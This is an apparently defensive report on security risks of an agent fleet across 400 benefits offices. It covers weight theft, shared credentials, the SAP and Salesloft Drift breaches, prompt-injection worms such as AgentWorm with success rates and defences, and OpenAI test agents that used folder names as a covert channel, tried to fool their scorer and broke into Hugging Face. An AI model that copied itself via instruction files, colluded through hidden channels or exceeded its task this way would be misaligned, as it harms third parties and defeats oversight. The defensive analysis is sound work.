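Unannounced changes to hosted models seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models from ten suppliers over more than four months. The checks tracked the probabilities that some services provide for each possible next word, because these shift when the model changes. They revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. When asked, two suppliers refused to give details, but one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

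*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on the many services that return only text. It uses prompts for which two or more words are tied as the most likely next word. A small change to the model can break the tie, so one word starts to appear more often. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones, and the researchers easily found suitable prompts for most of the services they tested. The agency could run such a check every morning. An alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful, so head office would have to rerun its test letters.

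A harder task is to detect a supplier that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this that requires a local copy of the model the supplier claims to use. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here, s is the surprise of each word or word fragment in the answer, which is higher the less likely the claimed model was to choose that word or fragment. H is the average surprise of the model's own choices at that point, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over the whole answer. The claimed model would very rarely write an answer with z above 3.

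Honest suppliers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. So the test first finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers balance out around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary services that they classed as honest. For each service, the test gave a false alarm in at most 7% of trials. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each test cost less than $0.16 in fees and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

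The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. When 10% of the answers came from one supplier's copy of that release, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time for short answers and 69% for longer ones. With longer answers from the developer's own copy, it almost never detected the substitution, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. An agency worried that its supplier had quietly gone back to an older version might therefore learn little from a passed test. A complete switch may be easier to detect, but the study didn't test that. The agency also couldn't use the method with models such as Claude, whose weights are not public.

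Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can issue a signed statement about the software it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a possible way to prove which model a service uses, though with trade-offs between security and speed. It also depends on the supplier's cooperation, so the agency would need to ask for these signed statements before signing the contract.

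## What a break-in at one site gives an attacker

Someone who breaks into a single benefits office gets that office's case files. If the office is part of a fleet, the intruder may also get things that work at other offices: a copy of the agent, keys that the offices share, a connection to head office, and sometimes the passwords of the engineers who look after every office.

### A private copy to practise on

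An office that runs the agent locally has the weights, system prompt and settings on its own server. An intruder who copies them can run the agent at home, where head office keeps no logs. If the copy takes two seconds to process a letter, the intruder can try 43,200 wordings a day. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent draft a payment to a new bank account without asking for evidence, the intruder will find about four a day. Without the copy, the intruder would have to post thousands of odd letters, and a caseworker would presumably ring head office about them. A wording that works on the copy will probably work in many of the other 399 offices.

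The weights also make more systematic searches possible. Smith and Ingram distinguish black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. A white-box attacker can calculate how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. One well-known method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, uses this to alter an image:

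x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here, x is the original image, L measures the model's error, ∇L shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error, and ε is a step too small for people to notice. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so attackers who target text use the same calculation to shortlist words to swap, then test the swaps.

Smith and Ingram doubt that real attackers need much of this mathematics. They note that attacks from academic papers may fail in practice, and that ordinary hacking is often easier for someone who already has access to the system. Trial and error on a stolen copy is probably the greater danger to the agency, since it takes hardly any skill.

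A copy may also contain personal data from other offices. Smith and Ingram describe an attack that reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. If head office had fine-tuned the agent on letters from all 400 offices, a thief in one town might recover details about claimants in another. Head office can remove names and account numbers before training, but an unusual life story can still identify somebody.

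Thieves can also demand a ransom. Infosecurity Magazine describes a September 2026 Google report on attackers who stole models, prompts and source code from companies in several industries, including healthcare, and threatened to publish the stolen material.

How much a thief gains depends on how much of the system was secret. If the agency uses a model that anyone can download, the weights are worth little, but the system prompt may still contain the agency's rules for identifying suspicious claims. Head office could keep those rules at the centre and apply them after the agent has drafted a payment, but every payment would then depend on the site's connection to head office.

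### How likely is a theft?

If each of the 400 offices has a 0.5% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 87%

One theft is enough, because all the copies are the same. The 0.5% is only an assumption, but the result shows how quickly a small local risk adds up:

| Places that hold a copy | At least one theft within a year | Within five years |
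|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% |
| 40 | 18% | 63% |
| 400 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Independence doesn't protect the agency here as it did against simultaneous breaches. If a tenth of the risk came from causes shared by all the offices, the yearly figure would still be about 84%.

To reduce the fleet's yearly risk to 1%, the agency would have to cut the risk at each office to about 0.0025%, 200 times lower than assumed. Keeping the model in four regional centres would be much easier and would reduce the yearly risk to 2%, even if each centre is no better guarded than an office. The agency could then also afford better guards.

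### RAND's advice on protecting weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how AI companies could protect their weights from theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was one of the authors, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
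- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and dishonest employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups.
- SL5: the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND considered this level unattainable in 2024.

From SL2 upwards, RAND advises organisations to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. It warns that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure extra copy, however good the security is elsewhere. If an agency keeps local copies at 400 offices, an attacker therefore only needs to break into the least secure one to steal the weights.

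SL3 calls for guarded or locked data centres, frequent searches for intruders, and software that lets authorised staff use the weights without easily copying them. An office with twelve staff and a server in a cupboard will not meet these requirements. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. With one local administrator per office, the agency would already have 400 people with access.

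RAND also assumed that the most advanced models take up terabytes of storage, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. A model small enough for an office server lacks this advantage. One with eight billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, is about 8 gigabytes. Over a 100-megabit connection, an intruder could send it out in 11 minutes, compared with 22 hours for a terabyte. Limiting the server's outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second would increase that to about 18 hours for the small model, but the file would still fit on a thumb drive.

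Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said at the time that an employee of an early customer had leaked the company's model, so the leak came from a customer's site.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind AI models and identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. A company can confine its weights to a few guarded servers, but know-how also exists in documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone with the weights can sometimes work out the methods used to create them.

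The agency's fraud-detection rules are more like know-how than weights, since they might fit on one page and a caseworker could memorise them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing such information so that few people and machines hold all of it. For example, an office that never handles housing claims does not need the rules for detecting housing fraud.

### What encrypted hardware changes

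Ordinary disk encryption protects the weights if a thief steals a server that is switched off. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls it can then read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the processor called the trusted execution environment. Head office releases the decryption key only if a signed statement from the processor shows that nobody has changed the server's software.

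RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. That judgement is more than two years old and may understate what an organisation can buy today.

Even if the weights were perfectly encrypted, an intruder in the office could still send letters to the running agent and read its answers, although head office could log each attempt and cut the intruder off by withholding the key at the next restart. The intruder could also still read case files on caseworkers' screens. Each office would need a network connection to get the key, so a power cut followed by a network failure could leave it without its agent.

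The hardware also has to withstand physical attacks, and a burglar has more time alone with a server in a local office than in a guarded data centre. Encrypted hardware would make local copies considerably safer, but it would still be better to have few of them.

### Keys built into the common package

All 400 offices install the same package. Developers sometimes build a password or key into such a package so that every office can connect as soon as it installs the software. Anyone who extracts the password or key from one office's copy can pose as any office, even if the package is signed, because signing doesn't hide what's inside.

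On the figures above, the agency would have an 87% chance of losing such a key each year. Head office would have to give all 400 offices a new key before blocking the stolen one, because blocking it would lock them all out. If it sent the new key in an ordinary update, an intruder who still had access at one of the offices would receive it too.

The safeguard is a separate identity for each office. During installation, the office's server creates its own pair of keys, ideally in a security chip that never releases the secret key, and head office stores only the public key. If office 212 reports a break-in, head office can block that office alone. An intruder who controls the server can still get the chip to sign requests, but can't take the secret key away to use later.

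The weak point is enrolment, when a new server has to prove that it belongs to the agency before it has an identity of its own. If every installer contains the same enrolment password, the agency has a shared secret again, and a thief could use it to register a fake 401st office. Head office can instead send each office a code that works once and expires after a day.

### What an office's credential opens at head office

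The live connection also runs upwards. The agent needs a credential to fetch updates, look up claimants and send in logs, and an intruder who takes over the office's server can use that credential for anything head office allows. At the agency, this might include:

| Permission | What an intruder could do with it | A narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Download updates | Receive every new version of the model and prompt | Only the versions approved for that office |
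| Send in logs | Delete traces of the break-in | Add new entries but never read or delete old ones |
| Look up claimants | Read case files from the whole country | Only the files assigned to that office |
| Send in corrected drafts | Poison the next version of the model | A fixed number of examples per office |
| Report faults | Read other offices' reports, including any passwords in them | Only the office's own reports |

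Head office's own systems have to enforce these limits. If the central database accepts whatever office number a request contains, an intruder at office 212 can ask for the files of office 213. The database should instead determine the office from the request's credential.

Limiting the number of look-ups also helps. If each office has 20,000 claimants and handles 200 letters a day, head office could allow it 400 look-ups a day. An intruder would then need 50 days to copy that office's files. If the credential also gave access to the files of all eight million claimants, copying them would take about 55 years. But a daily limit won't stop a violent man looking for his former partner, because he needs only one look-up.

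Narrow permissions tend to widen. Claimants move, offices cover for each other during holidays, and staff ask for exceptions that nobody later cancels. Exceptions that expire after a week would slow this, though staff would have to keep renewing the ones they still need.

### How one customer account opened SAP's AI service

A supplier with many customers has to keep them separate even if one of them is malicious. *SAPwned*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a test in which this separation failed. Wiz researchers opened an ordinary customer account on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running AI models, and tried to reach other customers' data.

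SAP's service lets customers run their own code, so the researchers didn't need a flaw to get started. A network filter blocked that code from reaching SAP's internal systems. SAP's controls prevented the code from running as an administrator but accepted any other user ID, including 1337, which belonged to the filter. Because the filter didn't restrict its own traffic, code running under that ID could reach the internal network.

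Several systems there required no password. Six file stores contained code and training data, sorted by customer number. A log server exposed its own cloud keys. Another server installed software on all the machines behind the service and accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it. The researchers used it to start a program with full administrator rights.

That program could read other customers' models and data, as well as the keys those customers had stored for their accounts at other companies, such as Amazon. The researchers confirmed this by retrieving the keys from their own customer account.

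They also found keys that allowed them to change the software packages SAP used to run the service. A criminal with a single customer account could have put malware into those packages and compromised the master version. Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024, used two new flaws to get around SAP's first fix in February, and confirmed that SAP had fixed everything by 15 May. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

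Wiz argues that the takeover would have been a minor incident if the internal systems had required their own passwords. Reese and colleagues describe similar findings by Wiz at Hugging Face, where weak separation exposed customers' private models. They add that running models on an organisation's own premises doesn't by itself prevent such attacks.

A benefits office has less freedom than an SAP customer because it sends letters and logs to head office, rather than programs. The agency would be in a similar position to SAP if it let offices upload their own scripts, or if an agent at head office could run code that an office sent.

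The strongest safeguard is to give each customer separate machines, databases and encryption keys. This costs more, because each customer's machines sit idle some of the time. The supplier still needs a management system that reaches all the machines, and an intruder who gets into that system can bypass the separation. According to Wiz, the links between such systems and the machines that run customers' code are a common weakness.

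### The market for stolen AI access

If the agency uses a hosted model, each office needs an API key, a credential that lets a program call the model. An intruder who steals the key can make money from it without reading any case files, because the supplier bills the agency for all use of the key, no matter who uses it.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers pass their customers' requests to official AI services, often with stolen keys, and charge much less than the official price. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, resellers were using accidentally exposed keys within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

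Okta, which makes login software, lists three losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation, and $25,000 billed to a software architect. The largest may also be one of the cases Unit 42 reported.

Attackers can get around strict login rules by using malware to copy the session token that keeps a user logged in. With this token, they need neither the password nor the second login step (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). A collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, released on 2 August 2026, contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys.

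Kirk found access on sale for 70% to 90% less than official subscription prices. Some of that access came from abuse of free trial credits, so the size of the market is a poor measure of theft. But stolen keys are clearly valuable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google found one server used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services.

A spending limit is the easiest safeguard, and it works much better with a separate key for each office. If an office normally uses $50 of model access a day, head office can set its limit at $100. A single key shared by all 400 offices would need a $40,000 limit to allow the same margin. The limit caps the financial loss, but an intruder can still stop the office's agent for the rest of the day by using up its allowance.

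Head office can also restrict each office's key to that office's network address, so a reseller elsewhere cannot use a copied key. An intruder inside the office's network can still use it, because the intruder's requests come from the approved address.

CloudSEK, quoted by Business Standard, warns that copied credentials can remain usable for weeks or months unless someone replaces them. Credentials that expire after an hour avoid this, but if the system that issues new ones stops running, every site will lose access within the hour.

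### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Head office may also hold credentials that open the offices' systems. Giving each office its own credential doesn't help if an attacker can steal them all from where head office keeps them.

Customers of Salesloft, a sales software company, suffered this kind of theft in 2025. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Drift accessed their Salesforce accounts with OAuth tokens, which let a program use an account without the password.

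An intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded material from several code repositories, according to The Record. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone tricked the Drift chatbot itself.

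Between 8 and 18 August, the thief exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for further credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud keys, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief also used tokens for another connection, Drift Email, to open a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google, where Larsen and his colleagues work, knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

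One of them, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days working out what it contained. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, because customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce told Cloudflare about the break-in on 23 August, six days after the export.

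Short-lived tokens would not necessarily have prevented this. Three minutes is well within the life of a one-hour token, and the thief had also stolen refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for such connections every week. About four and a half days passed between the thief's first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling within that period. Even then, it would have helped only if the thief could no longer get into the store holding the new secrets.

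Restricting the tokens to Drift's exact network addresses might have worked better. Larsen and colleagues list addresses the thief used, which belong to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and to two cloud companies, one of them Amazon. Amazon also hosted Drift, so a rule that admitted any Amazon address would have let some of the thief's logins through. An exact list would probably have blocked them, unless the thief had worked from inside Drift's own systems.

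Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage most reliably. A chatbot that records enquiries has to create support cases, but it probably doesn't need to export the text of every old one. At the agency, the offices could send head office the records it needs, so that head office holds no keys to their files. If head office urgently needed something else, it would have to wait for an office to respond.

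### Remote support and offices that only fetch

Support engineers often need more access than any chatbot does. If head office lets its engineers log in to every office's server, a thief with one engineer's password can read case files, change the system prompt and run programs in all 400 offices. The thief doesn't need a signed update, so none of the protections in the update channel apply. If each of ten engineers has a 0.5% chance of losing a password in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 5%.

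An intruder in one office can also steal such a password by breaking something minor, waiting for an engineer to log in and fix it, and copying the password or session from the server. The intruder can then use it to get into the other 399 offices.

Temporary credentials prevent an intruder in one office from using a captured credential to enter others, if each credential opens only a single office for an hour and is issued only after a second person approves it. The intruder then captures only a credential for a server they already control. But an attacker who takes over the system that issues these credentials can create one for any office. Head office will probably also keep an emergency account that skips approval, for days when the issuing system is down, and that account needs particularly careful protection.

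Offices can also refuse all incoming connections and contact head office themselves. Reese and colleagues describe a test server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that worked this way. The server ran untrusted programs from research teams, accepted no connections from outside, and checked a shared folder for new work about every ten minutes. A thief with a support password could not have logged in to it from the internet.

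Fetching is slower than remote access. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that finding out why a program had failed to start could take a long time, because the teams had to wait for the next check and then for the results. At the agency, somebody in the office would have to help the engineer by phone when a server broke down. An urgent fix could also reach an office up to ten minutes late, which is rarely a serious problem.

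The protection depends on what the office does with the material it fetches. If the server collects a list of commands every ten minutes and runs whatever it finds, an attacker who can edit the list controls the office almost as well as before. The server should accept only signed updates and a few fixed requests, such as restarting the agent or sending yesterday's logs. Engineers will sometimes need other requests, but adding one that runs any program they choose would restore remote control.

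## Spread from one instance to another

Separate credentials and fetch-only connections protect the links between head office and the 400 offices, but the offices' agents may also pass text to each other. When a claimant moves, the agent in the old office might write a handover note for the agent in the new one. An instruction that somebody planted in the old office's files can reach the new office in that note.

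### Channels between offices

At the benefits agency, a prompt injection could move between offices through:

- a shared mailbox, which several offices' agents read to pick up transferred claims;
- shared documents, such as a list of tips on unusual cases that any agent can add to;
- a common memory store, where an agent finds notes saved by agents in other offices;
- direct messages, in which one agent asks another to do something.

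A note in a shared memory store can reach any agent that searches for a related subject, whereas a direct message reaches one agent, usually once. An agent may retrieve the note months after head office has fixed the compromised agent at the office where it was written.

A letter that makes one agent redirect a payment is an ordinary prompt injection. It becomes self-spreading if it also makes the agent copy the letter's instructions into something that other agents read. Worms in package registries copy program code, but a self-spreading prompt is only text, so a virus scanner would probably not recognise it.

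Some channels between copies exist by accident. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which each agent is supposed to work alone. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, runs every agent in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine. The researchers started a small service in one container and could read it from another because both were on the same default network. The same attempt failed in Harbor, which gave each run its own network. A supplier that runs all 400 offices' agents in containers could easily leave them on a shared network without noticing.

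### From Morris II to AgentWorm

Researchers first demonstrated a self-spreading prompt in 2024 with Morris II, which moved between simple email assistants. The assistants looked up old emails when they drafted replies, so text from a planted email could end up in a reply and then in the recipient's archive. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II never took control of the assistants and stopped spreading once the assistants no longer looked up the planted email.

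One experiment tested a worm on OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers. An OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and, by default, can edit that file. The worm got agents to add it to the file, so it survived restarts and reached other agents in later conversations.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials in a closed testbed with five models. In 63% of trials, the worm stayed in the instructions, ran its task after a restart and passed itself on. This success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, and a fleet that runs one model would face that model's rate rather than the average.

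The worm's success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% when it could try each agent up to three times. Agents that exchange notes every working day would give the worm many more attempts.

In a separate test of 90 chains, the worm travelled up to five hops, the test's maximum. When each agent had to write out the message itself, the instructions became vaguer and lost their tone of authority along the way, and chains averaged only 3.0 hops. Chains averaged more than four hops when agents passed on a link to a fixed web page or an add-on package, because every agent then received the same text. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the degradation.

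A version of the OpenClaw worm adapted for Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with more built-in protection, succeeded in 57% of trials. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report a worm that spread between different agent programs over three hops without being adapted to each. They tested three programs, which they are not naming while the developers fix the problem, and have published few success rates so far. If the result holds up, an agency running two different agent systems could not assume that a worm in one would be unable to reach the other.

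### Which defences stopped AgentWorm?

Zhang and colleagues tried written warnings first because they are the easiest defence to add. They took the warnings from advice that OpenClaw users had published. Across the four models in this test, general advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest warning, which barred the agent from ever changing its own instructions because of a message, web page or add-on, reduced it to 37%. A line in the agency's system prompt would help, but it should not be the only defence.

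When the agents were blocked from running commands, the worm never carried out its task. It still got into the agents' instructions in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%, because agents can edit files and send messages with other tools. An agent in this state infects others without doing visible harm, so a head office that looked only for wrong payments could miss the infection for weeks.

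Isolating the agents' tools in a temporary container reduced the success rate to zero with every model, because any change to the standing instructions disappeared with the container at the end of the session. The agency can get the same protection by making the system prompt read-only in every office, so that only a signed update can change it. Memory is harder to protect this way, because an agent that forgets everything between sessions is less useful.

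OpenClaw included this isolation, but very few users seem to have turned it on. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on GitHub. None enabled isolation and only three restricted commands, although 51 required a login to reach the agent. These numbers probably overstate the problem in large organisations, because only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments and organisations with security teams rarely publish their configurations.

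The 63% rate is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The testbed had no people to notice an odd request, and none of the human conversation that would surround the worm's messages on a real channel. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and less successfully outside the testbed.

### An epidemic in 400 offices

To estimate how far the worm could spread, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from the study of infectious diseases. An infected agent contacts k others in each cycle, which for the agency might be a working day. Each contact succeeds with probability s, and staff clean up a share γ of the infected agents per cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again. In the long run, the share of infected agents settles at

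1 − γc/βc, where βc = ln(1 + k × s) and γc = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. If γc is larger than βc, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the infection dies out.

Suppose each office's agent contacts five others a day, the worm succeeds 63% of the time, and staff clean up 5% of infected offices a day. Then βc = ln(4.15) ≈ 1.423 and γc ≈ 0.051, so about 96.4% of the offices stay infected, or 386 out of 400. With other values, the result can be very different:

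| Contacts per day | Success rate | Cleaned up per day | Offices infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 5% | 386 |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 205 |
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 358 |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 211 |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | None |

Cutting contacts from five a day to one achieves surprisingly little while the worm succeeds most of the time. The infection dies out only if

k × s ≤ γ/(1 − γ)

To keep the infection from growing, staff would have to clean up about 76% of infected offices every day if there are five contacts and a 63% success rate, but only 5% if there is one contact and a 5% success rate.

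A prompt injection with a low success rate can still spread through a channel that many agents read. If ten agents read everything a compromised agent posts, a success rate slightly above 10% means that each message compromises more than one new agent on average. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate from published prompt injection rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in such a channel, even if all the agents ran the most resistant model in the study that reported those rates.

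### Testing the model's assumptions

The model treats all offices as equally connected, but a real agency probably has a few offices that write to all the others. Wu and colleagues describe an epidemic model that allows for this. For each type of agent, it multiplies the number of contacts by the chance that a contact succeeds and by the time an agent stays infected, then combines the results across types.

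Suppose ten of the 400 offices are regional offices, each of which writes to 39 local offices a day. Each of the 390 local offices writes to one regional office a day, chosen at random. An office therefore writes to an average of 1.95 others a day. If the worm succeeds 5% of the time and an office stays infected for ten days, then going by this average, one infected office would infect 0.975 others (1.95 × 0.05 × 10), and the infection should slowly die out.

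The number of infected offices would grow. On average, one infected local office infects half a regional office (1 × 0.05 × 10), and one infected regional office infects 19.5 local ones (39 × 0.05 × 10). One infected local office therefore leads to nearly ten more in two steps. Head office would benefit far more from protecting the ten regional offices than from protecting ten others picked at random.

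The success rate also varies. It falls as copies degrade, rises with repeated attempts, and depends heavily on what the receiving agent gets. Wu and colleagues found this last effect using 20 simulated office and technical tasks. Four models that accepted the test material in its original format did something prohibited in 0–5% of cases when they received a normal task. When the researchers added a record of earlier work that was about to end in a prohibited action and told the models to continue, the models carried out the action in 40–95% of cases.

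An agent that almost never makes a harmful plan may therefore follow one that another agent has started. A direct request for the same harmful action succeeded less often with every model, although for one the difference was only five percentage points. But each model did each task only once per condition, so zero harmful actions in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The harmful records came from a modified model and appeared as the agent's own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a note from another office. Wu and colleagues state that they did not observe an outbreak.

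The model assumes that staff clean up infected offices one by one at a steady pace, and this is the assumption that matters most for the agency. A head office that discovered a worm would more likely switch off all messages between offices, which would reduce k to zero. The final size of the outbreak would then depend on how quickly somebody noticed the worm. Starting from one infected office, with the figures in the first row of the table, the model gives about 15 infected offices after two days and 149 after four. Switching off messages on the second day would therefore stop the outbreak long before it reached the long-run figure of 386.

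When copies of the system fail at several offices, head office needs to check whether the failure spread between them, because identical agents can fail together without any contact. In a simulated stock market, Wang and Saxena had 400 trading agents respond to one fake headline. Each agent sold everything it had, and the market crashed in every run. Similarly, if a fraudster sent the same fraudulent letter to every office, cutting the links between offices would not stop the failures.

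### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No outsider had planted an instruction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

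The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a team of three at OpenAI for six days. The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

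The agents all installed software from the same internal package server. They could not message each other directly, but they could create folders on the server, and they used the folder names as messages. Many were working on tasks that probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the folder names were among these.

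The agents mainly looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. On 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal data, and hundreds joined in after another agent reproduced the method. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

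METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% joined in, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their task. Only a few agents had come up with the attack. This fits the distinction Wu and colleagues draw between starting a harmful plan and following one.

The agents also divided up the work. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked ruining their own chances in the test to run experiments that would give the group information. METR believes a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results, but the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR studied.

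OpenAI had closed an earlier version of the board only days before. Agents had been leaving notes in files on the package server since May, using a login that OpenAI had given them all. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights and took the server offline. It removed the shared login from new work and restricted what agents could request. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were writing messages as folder names.

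### What the incident means for a fleet

The incident shows that many instances of one model, or of a few closely related ones, can find a channel nobody designed, share what they learn and do harm together. Their common training may have contributed. OpenAI found that training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so every instance of the research model may have had this tendency. But there was no comparison group, so no one can say whether 1,200 agents built on unrelated models would have joined in as readily.

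The incident is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use, because these agents had hacking tasks, far more time than most customers' agents get, and fewer safeguards. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's software and system prompt, but this result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible for the incident. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and found several errors in the model's work.

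The incident is even weaker evidence of spread between separate customers of one supplier. All the agents ran inside one company's research environment and could write to the same server. Agents at two unrelated companies normally have nowhere that both can write to, and neither report contains evidence that they would find each other. The break-in at SAP's AI service shows that a supplier's separation of customers can fail, but the intruders were human researchers looking for a way through.

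The agency's 400 offices fall somewhere in between, because they belong to different towns but use the same head office systems. If every office's agent can file fault reports and read everyone else's, the agency has unintentionally given the agents a way to post messages to one another.

### Limits on messages between agents

OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and does not regard messages between agents as harmful in themselves. It is concerned about agents that have separate tasks and communicate through channels nobody provided. Head office could similarly close all channels except a few that it can log.

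To find the other channels, staff can put a random code where the agent in office 212 can write, then check whether the agent in office 213 can read it. Wu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, including some in which the second agent starts only after the first has finished, because a forgotten file can carry information between agents that never run at the same time. These tests find only the channels that staff think to try, and most people would have been unlikely to think of folder names on a package server.

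Forms are much safer than free text. A transferred claim might need only a claim number, a moving date and one of 20 reason codes, and ordinary software can reject anything else, which leaves no room for a planted instruction. Agents that were already trying to coordinate could in principle use the codes as signals, but that would be slow and conspicuous. Some cases need a written explanation, and a caseworker can read those notes before they leave the office. Reading five a day might take ten minutes.

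Handover notes should also leave out actions that are ready to carry out. When Wu and colleagues cut the harmful record short, one model carried out the prohibited action in six of the 22 cases where the remaining text contained a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it didn't. The notes should therefore give the new office's agent the facts of the claim and leave it to draft the payment from its own files. The researchers suggest that agents recheck their authority before such actions, but have not tested whether this works.

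Zha and Wang propose controlling what an agent reads back from storage. Their system labels any file that outside text may have influenced. It then either blocks the agent from reading the file or removes the agent's riskier tools once the agent has read it. They prove mathematically that no worm can persist under these rules, but the proof holds only if the labels are right. At the agency, one agent without access to payments could read incoming notes and fill in a form, and a second agent could draft the payment from the form. This takes more computing time, and the second agent will miss any detail that the form has no field for.

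Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. If the same unusual sentence appears in notes from ten offices within a day, head office should find out why, though the repetition will be harder to spot if agents rephrase the text. OpenAI now uses software to read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached that conclusion after the break-in, when it already knew what to look for.

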